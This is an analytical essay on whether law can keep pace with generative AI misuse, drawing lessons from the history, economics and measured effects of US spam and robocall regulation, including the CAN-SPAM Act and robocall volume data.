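# Can Regulation Keep Pace with Generative AI Misuse? Lessons from Spam and Robocall Law

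## The claim that law always lags, and the economics of bulk abuse

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, whether lawful advertising or fraud. A robocall is a phone call that a machine dials or that plays an artificial or prerecorded voice. Many robocalls are lawful, such as a clinic's appointment reminders. The United States has had a federal statute on automated calls since 1991 and one on commercial email since 2003. Other countries have written their own laws, some with quite different approaches, and email providers, phone companies and banks have added filters, technical standards and checks. These measures all target one simple kind of wrong, in which a single sender reaches millions of people at almost no cost per message.

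Generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request, makes that kind of abuse even easier. Many people doubt that regulation can keep pace with its misuse, usually because they believe law always lags behind technology. Spam and robocalls have been around long enough to test how far that is true.

### The pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the belief that law always lags its best-known form in a 1980 book. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the passage that later writers cite. Society can steer a technology early on, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control becomes costly because the technology has by then acquired customers, jobs, and companies with money to defend them. Collingridge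 did not think the problem hopeless, and he advised keeping several technical options open so that society never depends on any one of them. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

The American law professor Gary Marchant and his co-authors call the mismatch between technology and law the "pacing problem". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that the gap is widening because technology is speeding up while legal institutions, if anything, are slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, and agencies are slowed by the procedure and analysis that a new rule requires, which lawyers call ossification. Courts take years. In 2001, a US appeals court ruling on Microsoft's conduct of six years earlier remarked that six years was an eternity in the computer industry. As a result, some problems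 fall under obsolete rules and others under no effective oversight.

*Regulation of Emerging Risks*, an article on US agencies, combines the two arguments. An agency needs a good deal of evidence before it can issue a rule that will stand, so it waits. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and gains political allies, and by the time the agency could justify a rule, the industry can block it. On this account, delay leads to more delay, which is the strongest reason to think that lag is built into the system rather than bad luck in particular cases. Writers still take the pattern as given. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats it as the classic course of events, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on using law to guide the behaviour of AI systems, expects the problem to return with each markedly different generation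 of AI.

### Old law, and the case for waiting

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has criticized this claim in much of her work. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses (2003) points out that people who say the law cannot keep up rarely explain what keeping up would mean. Most inventions need no legal response because general law already covers what people do with them, as the law of murder applies whatever the weapon. When a new case does raise a doubt, somebody sues, and the court has to decide it whether or not the legislature has acted. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) also objects to the picture of a race because it treats law and technology as two objects with measurable positions on one track. She instead lists four ordinary problems: a new activity may need a special rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, the old rule may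 cover too much or too little, or the reason for it may have disappeared.

Hasty rules can also make the lag worse. Bennett Moses imagines a rule that makes the driver of a horse-drawn carriage liable for hitting a pedestrian. If the rule is a precedent, a judge can extend it to cars by analogy, but a statute probably won't cover cars until the legislature amends it. Similarly, the US Audio Home Recording Act set up royalties for digital recording devices and lost nearly all its importance once people copied music on ordinary computers. The usual remedy is a technology-neutral rule, which names the conduct or harm rather than the device. Bennett Moses thinks drafting alone cannot solve the problem, because no drafter can foresee every later device and still write a clear and precise rule.

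Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that general law on fraud, injury and contract is nearly always enough. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes. Like Marchant, he accepts that rulemaking ossifies, but he draws the opposite lesson. If agencies cannot update their rules, he argues, a rule written early for a particular technology will be wrong for a long time and will benefit the large incumbents who helped to shape it. For spam and robocalls, his argument is about half right. A scam call was fraud long before anyone wrote a robocall statute. But a fraud case needs a defendant who can be found and a victim who thinks the loss is worth a lawsuit, and a person who loses ten seconds to a junk message will not sue over it. Bennett Moses notes that people take part in court cases and politics only when their own stake is high enough to justify the time.

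Others defend delay without claiming that old law suffices. The legal scholar Roger Dworkin, whose advice on biomedical questions Bennett Moses adopts in part, would "begin by assuming that no legal response is necessary". Robertson (2023), in *Timing the Regulatory Tightrope*, argues on economic grounds that when a product is new, regulators know little about it and few people use it, so a mistaken rule is likely and a good one gains little. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance: a legislature that waits keeps the right to act later without the obligation. That option has value only if the legislature can still act later, which *Regulation of Emerging Risks* doubts. Robertson also warns that waiting too long is dangerous.

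Collingridge's dilemma applies only partly to junk messages. The shortage of knowledge hardly arises, since anyone with an inbox could see the harm. Entrenched interests are partly present, because direct marketers and phone companies can lobby but criminal gangs cannot. Spam is hard to regulate because spammers adapt, rewriting their messages as soon as a filter starts to catch them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* comes near this point in a review of forty years of environmental and safety regulation. It found that regulation of car exhaust started late and then caught up, because the harm came from known gases that engineers could measure and reduce. Results were poorer where the risk depended on how people behaved in response. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* uses the term "reactive" for risks like spam, where the people under a rule may find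 a way round it.

### Rule lag and effect lag

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two delays as one. *Rule lag* is the time between an abuse becoming common and a legal rule covering it. *Effect lag* is the time between that rule and a measured fall in the abuse, if one comes. The deadlocked legislatures and slow agencies that Marchant describes are a cause of rule lag. Bennett Moses and Dickinson also mostly address rule lag, by pointing to rules that already existed. Neither side settles whether the abuse declines once a rule covers it.

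Evidence of a long rule lag would be years in which an abuse was common but prosecutors or victims had to let it go because no law covered it. An older law that already covered the abuse would be evidence against a long lag. The lag can differ within a single kind of abuse. *The Role of Public Policy in the Fight Against Spam* (Scott, 2004) cites an April 2003 study of 1,000 spam messages by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices. Two-thirds of the messages were illegitimate in some way. Much of that mail was presumably already unlawful as deception, so its rule lag was close to zero. No general rule forbade honest but unwanted advertisements, however.

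Effect lag is harder to establish because it requires consistent measurements before and after the rule. A prompt and lasting fall in abuse would count against the pessimists, provided nothing else explains it, such as better filters or senders switching to text messages. Comparison with a country that did not adopt the rule helps to separate these causes. If abuse continues at the same level, the speed of legislation was probably not the problem, and passing the same rule five years earlier would not have worked either. However, the rule may still have had an effect, because abuse might have grown without it.

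### How an email and a phone call travel

An email starts on the sender's computer or at the sender's email provider. The sending machine looks up which mail server accepts messages for the recipient's address, connects to it, and sends the message. The receiving server may refuse it immediately, for example because the sending machine is on a blacklist. If the server accepts it, filtering software sorts it into the inbox or the junk folder, or deletes it. The "From" address is text that the sender's software writes, and the original email system could not check it. Showing a false address or a false caller number is called *spoofing*.

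The sending machine may not belong to the spammer either. Many spammers use a botnet, a network of other people's computers controlled by hidden software. Anyone who traces such a message finds a household PC whose owner knows nothing about it. Routing spam through other countries adds to the difficulty. Scott quotes a June 2004 estimate by Steve Linford, director of the blacklist operator Spamhaus, that American spammers were sending up to 70 percent of all spam through Chinese internet companies.

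A phone call usually passes through more companies. The caller's phone company, the originating provider, starts the call. Unless it also serves the recipient, it passes the call to one or more intermediate providers, which are wholesalers that carry traffic for other phone companies. The terminating provider rings the recipient's phone. If the call comes from abroad, the first company to bring it into the country is the gateway provider. Each company knows which company handed it the call, because it has to bill that company, but it can handle the call without knowing who made it.

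On the old copper network, the local phone company knew which wire a call came from and normally supplied the caller's number itself, although businesses with their own switchboards could set theirs. With internet calling, the caller's software sends a short set-up message that includes the calling number, and the caller can enter any digits unless the originating provider checks them. Some callers have honest reasons to change the number, such as a doctor who phones from home and shows the clinic's number. The same software lets one computer start thousands of calls at once. An overseas call centre can send them over an ordinary internet connection to a gateway provider and pay no international toll, only a wholesale rate of a fraction of a cent per minute. Most people who answer hang up within seconds, which keeps the charge for each call low.

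### The arithmetic of bulk abuse

The sender's side of all this fits into one line:

profit = N(d·r·m − c) − F − q·L

Here N is the number of messages, d is the share delivered, r is the share of recipients who pay, m is the margin on each sale, and c is the cost of sending one message. F is the fixed cost, such as software and staff, q is the chance that the sender gets caught, and L is the penalty. The bracket is the earnings per message. If it is even slightly above zero, the sender does best by sending as many messages as possible, but if it is below zero, no volume will make a profit.

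Filters and call blocking lower d. Public warnings and bank holds on suspicious payments lower r. Tracing raises q, and statutes set L. Very little affects c, and a tiny c distinguishes spam from older junk mail. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites a cost of $250 to $1,000 per thousand pieces of postal advertising, with an average response rate of 2.15 percent. For email, it cites reports of a retail price just under $80 per *million*.

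Their paper is also the best source for r, which researchers outside the spam trade could previously only guess. The team infiltrated Storm, a large botnet of the time, by running eight of the relay machines that passed its operators' instructions to infected computers. When instructions for a pharmacy campaign came through, the team replaced the web links with links to a harmless copy of the pharmacy site. Storm sent the same spam to the same people as it would have anyway, but anyone who clicked landed on the copy. Visitors could fill a shopping cart there, but got an error page when they pressed "Checkout". The team counted each such attempt as a sale, though it could not confirm that the buyer would have paid.

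In 26 days in the spring of 2008, the relays handled 347,590,389 pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them, or 23.8 percent. The number that reached an inbox is unknown, but in the team's test accounts Gmail let through roughly 7 in 100,000 and Hotmail none. The emails led to 10,522 site visits and 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88, or one attempt per 12.4 million messages and about 0.8 cents in revenue per thousand. At that response rate, postal advertising at the cheapest price above would have cost some $3 million per customer.

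Even email looks unprofitable on these figures. The spammer was probably an affiliate who kept around half of each sale, so d·r·m was about $3.93 per million messages, while the retail price of sending them was nearly $80. Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid no retail price, since it used nearly the same mix of addresses as the campaigns that spread Storm. In that case c was almost zero, because the victims' computers sent the messages, and the main expense was F, which the team estimated as the wages of two or three good programmers.

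If a better filter halves d, the effect depends heavily on c. The table uses figures from the measured campaign, counts half the revenue as the spammer's, and leaves out fixed costs and penalties.

| Cost per million messages | Earnings, delivery as measured | Earnings, delivery halved |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,366 | $683 |
| $1 | $1,018 | $335 |
| $2 | $671 | −$12 |
| $80 (retail) | −$26,441 | −$27,124 |

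Halving delivery cuts the spammer's earnings by two-thirds if sending costs $1 per million messages, and makes the campaign lose money at $2. If sending is free, the spammer loses exactly half his earnings and carries on. The table also shows why better filters can bring more spam. At $1 per million, a sender whose delivery rate has halved has to send three times as many messages to earn the same amount. Bill Gates described this reaction in 2004, in a passage that Scott quotes, saying that spammers were "significantly cranking up the volume of emails they send".

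The inputs are uncertain. With only 28 events, chance alone could have put the count anywhere from about 19 to 40. Kanich and colleagues warn against using their rates in any other context, and earlier figures differ considerably. Scott reports an estimate of 0.05 cents per email, or $500 per million, alongside a bulk emailer's testimony that he could profit from fewer than one response in a million. Both can hold only if that emailer paid far less than the estimate or made more than $500 on each sale. The general result is more reliable than the exact numbers because it follows from c being very small.

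The expected penalty is q·L, the chance of being caught times the fine, so a large L does little when q is tiny. The researchers' relays saw only about 1.5 percent of Storm, and the team extrapolated, with many caveats, to yearly pharmacy revenue of $3.5 million for the whole network, or $1.75 million for the spammers' half. If a court would fine the spammers $10 million and the chance of catching them in a given year were one in a thousand, the expected penalty would be $10,000 a year, about half a percent of their income. A $100 million fine would raise it to $100,000, still under 6 percent of their income, and few spammers could pay such a fine. With the original fine and a one-in-five chance of capture, the expected penalty would be $2 million a year, more than the spammers take in.

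The formula assumes that spammers weigh average gains against average losses, but prison may frighten people more than that calculation suggests. The chance of being caught probably also rises with volume, as complaints accumulate. Still, the formula explains why the same statute can deter some senders and not others. A shop that emails customers under its own name is easy to find. If it expected to earn $20,000 from an unlawful campaign, an even chance of a $50,000 fine would be enough to stop it.

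## What the spam and robocall figures show

Nobody has a full count of spam or robocalls, because each email provider and phone company sees only its own traffic. The usual estimates come from businesses that sell filters and call blockers, while the US government mostly publishes counts of complaints. Some of these figures show opposite trends.

### Spam sent and spam delivered

Email-security companies, which count the messages that pass through their filters, put spam at roughly half of all email in 2003, well over 80 percent around 2009, and a little under half in the mid-2020s. These percentages make the rise and fall look smaller than they were, since there are nearly six spam messages for every legitimate one at 85 percent and less than one at 45 percent. But the share is a poor guide to spam volume, because it also falls when shops and banks send more receipts and notices. Companies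 also differ on what to count as spam, since recipients disagree about messages such as newsletters that people signed up for and forgot.

The share counts the spam that is sent, and far less reaches an inbox. Gmail's filter let through about one in 14,000 of the Storm botnet's pharmacy emails, though a more careful sender would get more through.

Some junk still arrives. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report by Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025) for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 63 percent of American adults said they get scam emails at least weekly. Only slightly more, 68 percent, said the same of scam calls. The survey measured how often people get scams rather than how many they get, though, and some people may count emails they find in their junk folder. One scam email a week is a small fraction of what spammers send to a typical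 address.

### Robocalls

Most published figures on American robocalls come from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app. *Scam Robocalls* (2022), by the National Consumer Law Center and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, lists YouMail's totals as 47.8 billion calls in 2018, 58.5 billion in 2019, 45.9 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centres, and 50.5 billion in 2021. According to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, the total has since stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025.

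The total number of robocalls held steady from 2024 to 2025, but more of them were unwanted. YouMail sorts robocalls into notifications, payment reminders, and a combined class of scams and telemarketing, which it treats as unwanted. Murray and colleagues report that unwanted calls averaged 2.14 billion a month in 2024, or about 25.7 billion over the year. In 2025 they rose about 15 percent, to nearly 30 billion, while all other robocalls fell by about the same percentage, from roughly 27 billion to 23 billion.

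The shares YouMail published before 2022 covered only scam calls. They imply 17.7 billion scam calls in 2018, 25.8 billion in 2019, and about 21 billion in each of the next two years. The figure of nearly 30 billion for 2025 also includes telemarketing, so it is not directly comparable. Murray and colleagues compare scam and telemarketing calls in 2019 and 2025 and find the 2025 number only slightly higher. Alex Quilici, YouMail's chief executive, told them that unwanted calls fell until late 2023 and then climbed, with unlawful telemarketing growing fastest because enforcement had concentrated on fraud.

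The newest figures are better. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) describes a comeback, with 4.35 billion calls in July 2026, more than 15 percent above the October 2025 low, but notifications account for nearly all of the increase. By YouMail's categories, they rose from 0.97 to 1.56 billion, while unwanted calls were about 2.1 billion in both months. July's unwanted calls were also almost exactly at the 2024 monthly average, so the 2025 surge had receded by then. The total for the twelve months to July 2026 was 48.7 billion, the lowest since September 2022.

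### How YouMail makes its estimate

*U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) explains how YouMail makes its estimates. The company's apps answer over a billion live calls a year, on more than 20 million phone numbers. Software identifies robocalls from the sound of the recording, the calling pattern and user reports, and YouMail then extrapolates to the whole country. Even if all billion calls were robocalls, they would be only about 2 percent of the annual national estimate.

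Scaling up works if YouMail's users resemble everybody else. They may well get more junk calls than average, since people install a call blocker because such calls bother them. That would inflate the total but distort the trend much less, as long as the same sort of people keep using the app. The sorting of calls into categories is also a weak point. YouMail describes the loan offers that dominated 2025 as "at best illegal telemarketing and at worst a scam", and it counts a payment reminder as wanted even if the recipient never owed the debt.

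The estimate also includes calls that YouMail's app blocked before the user's phone rang, but it probably misses calls that a phone company blocked before they reached the app. It therefore falls somewhere between the number of calls sent and the number received, and it can't be compared directly with spam's share of email.

YouMail sells protection from robocalls, so it has a commercial interest in making them seem common. That doesn't show that it manipulates its figures, and it publishes falls as well as rises. Truecaller, a Swedish rival with the same interest, reports higher numbers, with 3.1 billion unwanted calls a month in the year to September 2025, up from 2.7 billion the year before. That increase of 15 percent is close to YouMail's. Another blocker, Nomorobo, counts only the calls it stops for its own customers. Its *Annual report 2025* (2026) gives a total of 86 million for the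 year and classes an estimated 13 million of them, or 15 percent, as attempts to steal money. If that is typical, most unwanted robocalls are sales calls, many of them unlawful, rather than attempted theft.

Careless labeling also causes errors. AARP, the American association for older people, has written that scam calls fell from 58.5 billion in 2019 to 52.5 billion in 2025, but those are YouMail's totals for all robocalls, including legitimate calls such as pharmacy reminders. CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* makes the opposite mistake by giving the number of unwanted calls as the number of robocalls.

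### Complaints

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, reports each year on complaints about automated calls, unwanted sales calls and false caller ID. *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*, an article in the trade publication In Compliance, gives a total of 906,622 informal complaints for 2020 to 2024, but that number counts alleged violations. The FCC may count a single complaint up to three times if it mentions, for example, a recorded voice, a false number and a breach of the Do Not Call rules, according to its *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025). The largest category, sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list, has 391,418 entries, so the number of complaints must lie between that and 906,622.

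The FTC runs the Do Not Call list, where people register their numbers to refuse sales calls, and takes complaints about both live callers and robocalls. The table shows the FTC's figures for years ending in September, from its *DNC Data Book 2025*, alongside the FCC's count and YouMail's estimate.

| Year | All robocalls, billions | Do Not Call complaints | Violations alleged to the FCC |
|---|---|---|---|
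| 2020 | 45.9 | – | 212,400 |
| 2021 | 50.5 | 5,008,987 | 229,685 |
| 2022 | 50 to 55 | 3,054,237 | 169,465 |
| 2023 | 50 to 55 | 2,118,808 | 135,268 |
| 2024 | 52.8 | 2,085,410 | 159,804 |
| 2025 | 52.5 | 2,618,077 | – |

Complaints fell steeply after 2021, as unwanted calls did for a time, and then increased. The FCC's complaint count rose by 18 percent in 2024 and the FTC's by 26 percent in 2025. Complaints and call estimates have recently moved in roughly the same direction, though they differ over the longer run. In announcing its 2025 figures, the FTC wrote that unwanted calls "remain about 48% lower than in FY 2021", but the 48 percent drop was in complaints. YouMail's estimate of all robocalls was 4 percent higher in 2025 than in 2021.

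The two series together show that people have become less likely to complain about any given robocall. The FTC received about one complaint for every 15,000 robocalls in 2021 and about one for every 33,000 in 2025. There are at least two possible explanations. People may have given up complaining because nothing seemed to come of it, in which case the lower complaint rate means little. Or more phones may now silence or label suspicious calls, so that fewer calls annoy anyone, which would be a real improvement that YouMail's estimate would partly miss. I suspect that both explanations are partly right, but complaint totals cannot show how much each contributes.

 

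The FCC is unsure how to measure progress. In *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026), it proposed rating phone companies on how well they protect customers. It asked the public what the limits of complaint data are, whether outside data sources have an interest in skewing the results, and whether phone companies might be the only source for some of the data.

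### Texts and money lost

A fall in calls means less if the callers have moved to text messages, and the evidence on texts is thin. Murray and colleagues report that scam texts nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, to an average of 19.2 billion a month, about nine times the number of unwanted robocalls. That estimate came from Robokiller, another blocking company. Robokiller got a new owner in 2024, who has stopped updating the estimate, so it cannot show whether scammers have since switched to texts. YouMail does not track texts closely, because so many now travel through iMessage and similar services. Quilici's "gut" feeling is that texts are increasing.

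Money lost is closer to what people care about than the number of calls. Americans who reported phone scam losses to the FTC lost an average of $3,172 in the first half of 2024 and $3,690 in the first half of 2025. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) gives $3,973 for the first half of 2026. The average loss to text scams was smaller and fell from $1,920 to $1,452 between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, though text scam losses still totaled $470 million in 2024. *Attorney General Formella Pushes Federal Government to Further Crackdown on Illegal Robocalls* (2026), from the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, puts combined losses from calls and texts at nearly $2 billion in 2025. Among call, text and email scams, those that start with a call have the highest average loss per victim.

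A few very large losses can raise an average greatly, and the FTC's figures for phone scams include calls from live people. Losses can also grow while calls decline. In the profit formula, a scammer who targets well sends fewer messages (N) but persuades a larger share of the people he reaches (r) or takes more from each (m). Quilici gives better targeting as one reason call volume is below its peak.

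Reported losses are also far too low. In the Pew survey, about three-quarters of the people who had lost money to a scam said they did not tell the police. If the same proportion failed to tell the FTC, and their losses were of similar size, the $2 billion reported would imply actual losses of $8 billion. People with large losses are probably more likely to report them, which would make $8 billion too high, but many who go to the police never contact the FTC, which would make it too low. Truecaller's estimate is much higher, at $29.8 billion for 2021 alone. The National Consumer Law Center and the Electronic Privacy Information Center compare that with yearly FTC totals of "$400,000 to $700,000", evidently a slip for millions, so Truecaller's figure is more than 40 times the official one. Given this gap, the reported totals are a poor measure of the size of the problem, but they can show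 whether it is growing or shrinking if people's readiness to report stays about the same.

### Two outcomes

The figures have faults, but they support a contrast between email and the phone. Spam makes up about the same share of email as it did in 2003, but filters stop enough of it that most people can live with the rest. Unwanted robocalls still get through. The nearly 30 billion in 2025 come to roughly 110 for each American adult, or two a week, which fits the 68 percent who told Pew that they get at least one scam call a week. Both kinds of abuse cost the sender almost nothing and attract the same mixture of pushy advertisers and criminals. Slow legislation doesn't explain the difference either, because the federal law on automated calls came twelve years before the one on email.

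## The CAN-SPAM Act and its measured effect

Congress took about six years to pass a law on spam. Several bills failed, according to a history of the spam trade on Safari Books Online, before President George W. Bush signed the Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing (CAN-SPAM) Act in December 2003. The law took effect on January 1, 2004.

The rule lag looks shorter when measured from the surge in spam. In the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, Congress estimated that unsolicited commercial email had grown from 7 percent of all email in 2001 to more than half, so the surge was only two or three years old when the Act passed. The FTC was already using older law against fraudulent spam. It had worked on more than 60 spam cases by September 2004, but only 20 of its cases had used the new Act by December 2005, so at least 40 rested on older law. The six years of failed bills therefore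 matter mainly for honest but unwanted advertising, most of which the Act left lawful.

### What the Act requires and what it allows

The Act covers email whose main purpose is to advertise a product or service. The "From" line and routing information must not mislead, a rule that also covers receipts and account notices. The subject line must not deceive people about the contents. Every advertising email must include a valid postal address and a working way to opt out, and must be identified as an advertisement unless the recipient agreed to receive it. The opt-out must work for at least 30 days after the message is sent. Once someone opts out, the sender has ten business days to stop sending them advertisements and may not pass their address on. A company that pays somebody else to send its advertisements is also liable.

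The Act lets companies email people without their consent until they opt out, and recipients must opt out of each company's emails separately. If 5,000 businesses each lawfully send someone one advertisement, that person must opt out 5,000 times to stop further emails. Some anti-spam campaigners said at the time that Congress was legalizing junk mail. The Act doesn't cover phishing, in which a criminal poses as a bank or another trusted company to steal passwords, because phishing messages don't advertise anything. The FTC saw no need to change this because fraud law already applied.

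Recipients cannot sue under the Act. The FTC enforces it, along with other federal agencies in the industries they supervise, and the Department of Justice can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general may claim up to $250 per message, and internet providers up to $100 per message with a false header or $25 for most other violations. Except for false headers, damages are capped at $2 million for states and $1 million for providers. A court can triple the award for deliberate violations. A provider that received a million messages with forged headers could therefore claim $100 million.

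In the profit formula, this makes L very large and q very small. The FTC listed three obstacles in spam cases: finding the spammer, proving he was responsible, and collecting the money. Internet providers had some success, and EarthLink won a $15.4 million judgment. But a lawyer quoted in *Feds flop at stopping spam* (2005) argued that the FTC should bring more cases or Congress should let citizens sue.

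CAN-SPAM also displaced most state email laws. About three dozen states had passed one, and two of them banned commercial email without prior consent. The Act overrode any state law that specifically regulated commercial email, except where it prohibited falsity or deception, but kept general state law on trespass, contract and fraud. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes* says the industry supported the Act mainly because it overrode an "alarmingly broad" California law due to take effect on the same day. Several states had also required advertisers to begin the subject line with "ADV:", which any filter could detect, and the Act overrode those rules too. Email providers could still block messages that complied with the Act.

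### Why there is no Do Not Email list

Congress asked the FTC whether the Do Not Call list could be copied for email. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against it and warned that spammers would treat the list as a "National Do Spam Registry". Telemarketers have little need for a list, because phone numbers have ten digits and a machine can dial them in order. Email addresses vary almost without limit, so a spammer who guesses them sends most of his messages to addresses that don't exist, and providers respond by blocking everything from his machine. Fewer of his messages then reach real addresses, which makes a list of live ones valuable even though sending costs almost nothing. The FTC calculated that 300 million addresses would sell for $3 million at one cent each.

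Several firms proposed keeping the registry secret. Marketers would submit their mailing lists, and the FTC would return them with the registered addresses removed. But a spammer could compare the two versions and learn that every missing address was live. By repeating this with guessed addresses, the spammer could rebuild much of the registry. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, said it would tell all 42 million of its subscribers not to sign up if marketers received copies of the registry.

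Registering whole domains, such as every address at one company, would have avoided leaking individual addresses, but the FTC doubted that it could enforce such a list. Spammers could forge their addresses, so the agency would seldom know who had ignored or misused the registry. It therefore wanted email authentication, a check that a message really comes from the domain it names, to come first, and offered to reconsider a registry later if spam was still a serious problem. This reasoning was sound for criminal spam, but it left people without a single way to refuse lawful advertising, which honest marketers would presumably have respected.

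### Spam volume after 2004

The Act required a report on its effects within two years. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) judged the Act effective in getting legitimate marketers to follow its rules and in giving prosecutors and providers another ground for suing spammers, which they had used in more than 50 cases. The report credited better filters for the fall in spam reaching inboxes. America Online, for example, reported that the spam reaching its members fell 75 percent between 2003 and 2004. A Pew survey found that the share of email users annoyed by spam had dropped from 77 to 67 percent in about a year.

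Evidence on the amount of spam sent was weaker. One filtering company, MX Logic, reported that spam's share of email was nine percent lower in the first eight months of 2005 than a year earlier. Another, MessageLabs, put the share at 63 percent just before the Act and 65 percent in July 2005, after a peak in between. When it announced the report, the FTC also claimed that "rigorous law enforcement has had a deterrent effect on spammers", but it had no test that separated the effect of enforcement from that of filtering. According to *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working* (Mark, 2005), Lydia Parnes, the FTC's head of consumer protection, conceded that it was hard to "parse out" the credit.

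In *CAN SPAM Act: An Empirical Analysis*, the criminologist Alex Kigerl (2009) counted by month 2,071,965 spam emails from a public archive covering February 1998 to December 2008, whose owner had set up bait accounts for spammers to find. The monthly counts correlated well with the FTC's collection of spam (0.81). Kigerl then fitted an interrupted time series, a model that checks whether a trend breaks at a given date. It estimated a drop of about 12 percent at January 2004, which could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.69), so he concluded that the Act had no observable effect on volume. His master's thesis, *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl 2010), reports the same result from the same emails, so the two count as one test.

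The finding of "no observable effect" does not rule out a large effect. The counts varied so much from month to month that the 95 percent range around the estimate runs from a fall of about 55 percent to a rise of nearly 70 percent, so the test might have missed even a sudden halving of spam. It would probably also have missed a gradual effect, because it looked for a sudden shift in a single month. Kigerl acknowledges that the test cannot show what would have happened without the Act while the internet was growing fast. The result does make a sudden drop as large as America Online's 75 percent very unlikely for spam sent to the bait accounts, which fits the view that filters caused most of the improvement in inboxes.

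Bait accounts also capture only some commercial email. They never buy anything or join a mailing list, so they mostly attract senders who collect addresses without asking. A change in how ordinary shops treat their customers would hardly show up in an archive of this mail.

### Who obeyed

The best evidence on ordinary retailers comes from FTC staff, who tested 100 top online retailers in July 2005. All of them told recipients they could opt out and gave them a way to do it, and 89 percent honored the requests. The Act's clearest achievement was to give legitimate senders one national standard in place of several dozen state laws, which most of them followed. It is less certain how much of this compliance the Act caused, because nobody ran the same test before 2004 and Congress had found that some marketers already offered reliable opt-outs. The other 11 retailers still ignored opt-outs a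 year and a half after the Act took effect, even though they were well known and easy to find and sue.

Spammers behaved differently. Kigerl cites an earlier study in which a researcher read unsolicited advertisements one by one, in June 2004 and again in fall 2006, and checked whether they complied with the Act.

| | June 2004 | Fall 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages read | 1,133 | 801 |
| Subject line showed what was for sale | 44.8% | 47.3% |
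| Postal address | 33.8% | 10.4% |
| Working opt-out | 35.5% | 11.5% |
| All three | 14.3% | 5.7% |

The study left out phishing and other obvious scams, so compliance across all junk mail was probably lower still. Its subject-line test, though, was stricter than the law, which bans misleading subject lines but not vague ones. The later sample came from two email accounts instead of five, which may explain part of the drop, and again there is no sample from before the Act. In 2004, a quarter of the messages had an opt-out link that didn't work. By 2006 only 1.4 percent had a broken link and 87 percent had no opt-out at all, which suggests that spammers had stopped pretending to comply.

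Those dead links are a problem for Kigerl's own compliance figures, because his software searched for words such as "unsubscribe" and would have counted a dead link as compliance. He found no significant change in opt-outs or postal addresses after the Act. The share of subject lines that matched the message fell by about nine percentage points, from 81 percent. However, the software and a human checker agreed poorly on which ones matched, and the decline had begun in 2002, before the Act.

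The Act's labeling requirement did no better. Sexually explicit advertisements must carry a warning in the subject line, but one large provider told the FTC in 2005 that 25 percent of such mail did. A national requirement to tag advertisements "ADV:" would probably have had similarly low compliance.

### Trials, fines and prison

Kigerl's later research measured enforcement month by month instead of comparing the years before and after the Act. *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2014), a doctoral dissertation, used 5,490,905 spam emails received in the United States between March 1998 and November 2013 and controlled for economic and technological trends. *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) summarizes the main results. When more spammers were on trial or convicted, less spam arrived the following month. Fines had no detectable effect. More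 total days in detention were associated with less spam, but more news reports about detentions were associated with more spam. Kigerl suggests that short detentions embolden other spammers by making the punishment look trivial.

The result on fines fits the profit formula if spammers earn a lot and courts rarely collect. The result on prison is less certain. *Deterring Spammers*, the journal article from this research, took its enforcement measures from news articles, so it misses convictions that no newspaper reported. Prosecutors may also act when spam is at its worst, and it may then fall without their help. The dissertation compared 17 measures of spam with 11 measures of enforcement and publicity. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about nine of those 187 combinations would look significant by chance alone. Kigerl wants Congress to provide for more and longer prison sentences. The evidence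 makes that reasonable to test, but it is far from proving that longer sentences work.

Some of the apparent deterrence may be relocation. *Email spam origins* (2016) used the same emails and found that more trials and more press attention predicted less spam linked to the United States, especially spam using American domain names. A spammer can cheaply register a domain abroad and keep emailing Americans.

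### Opt-in laws abroad

Unlike CAN-SPAM, the European Union's 2002 directive on electronic privacy, Australia's Spam Act 2003 and Canada's 2014 law require consent for marketing email, with exceptions, typically for a company's existing customers. The European and Australian rules came into force within months of CAN-SPAM, while filters were improving everywhere, so their effect is hard to isolate. These laws can be enforced only against senders the authorities can reach, which is one reason Australia signed an agreement with Britain and the United States to cooperate on spam cases.

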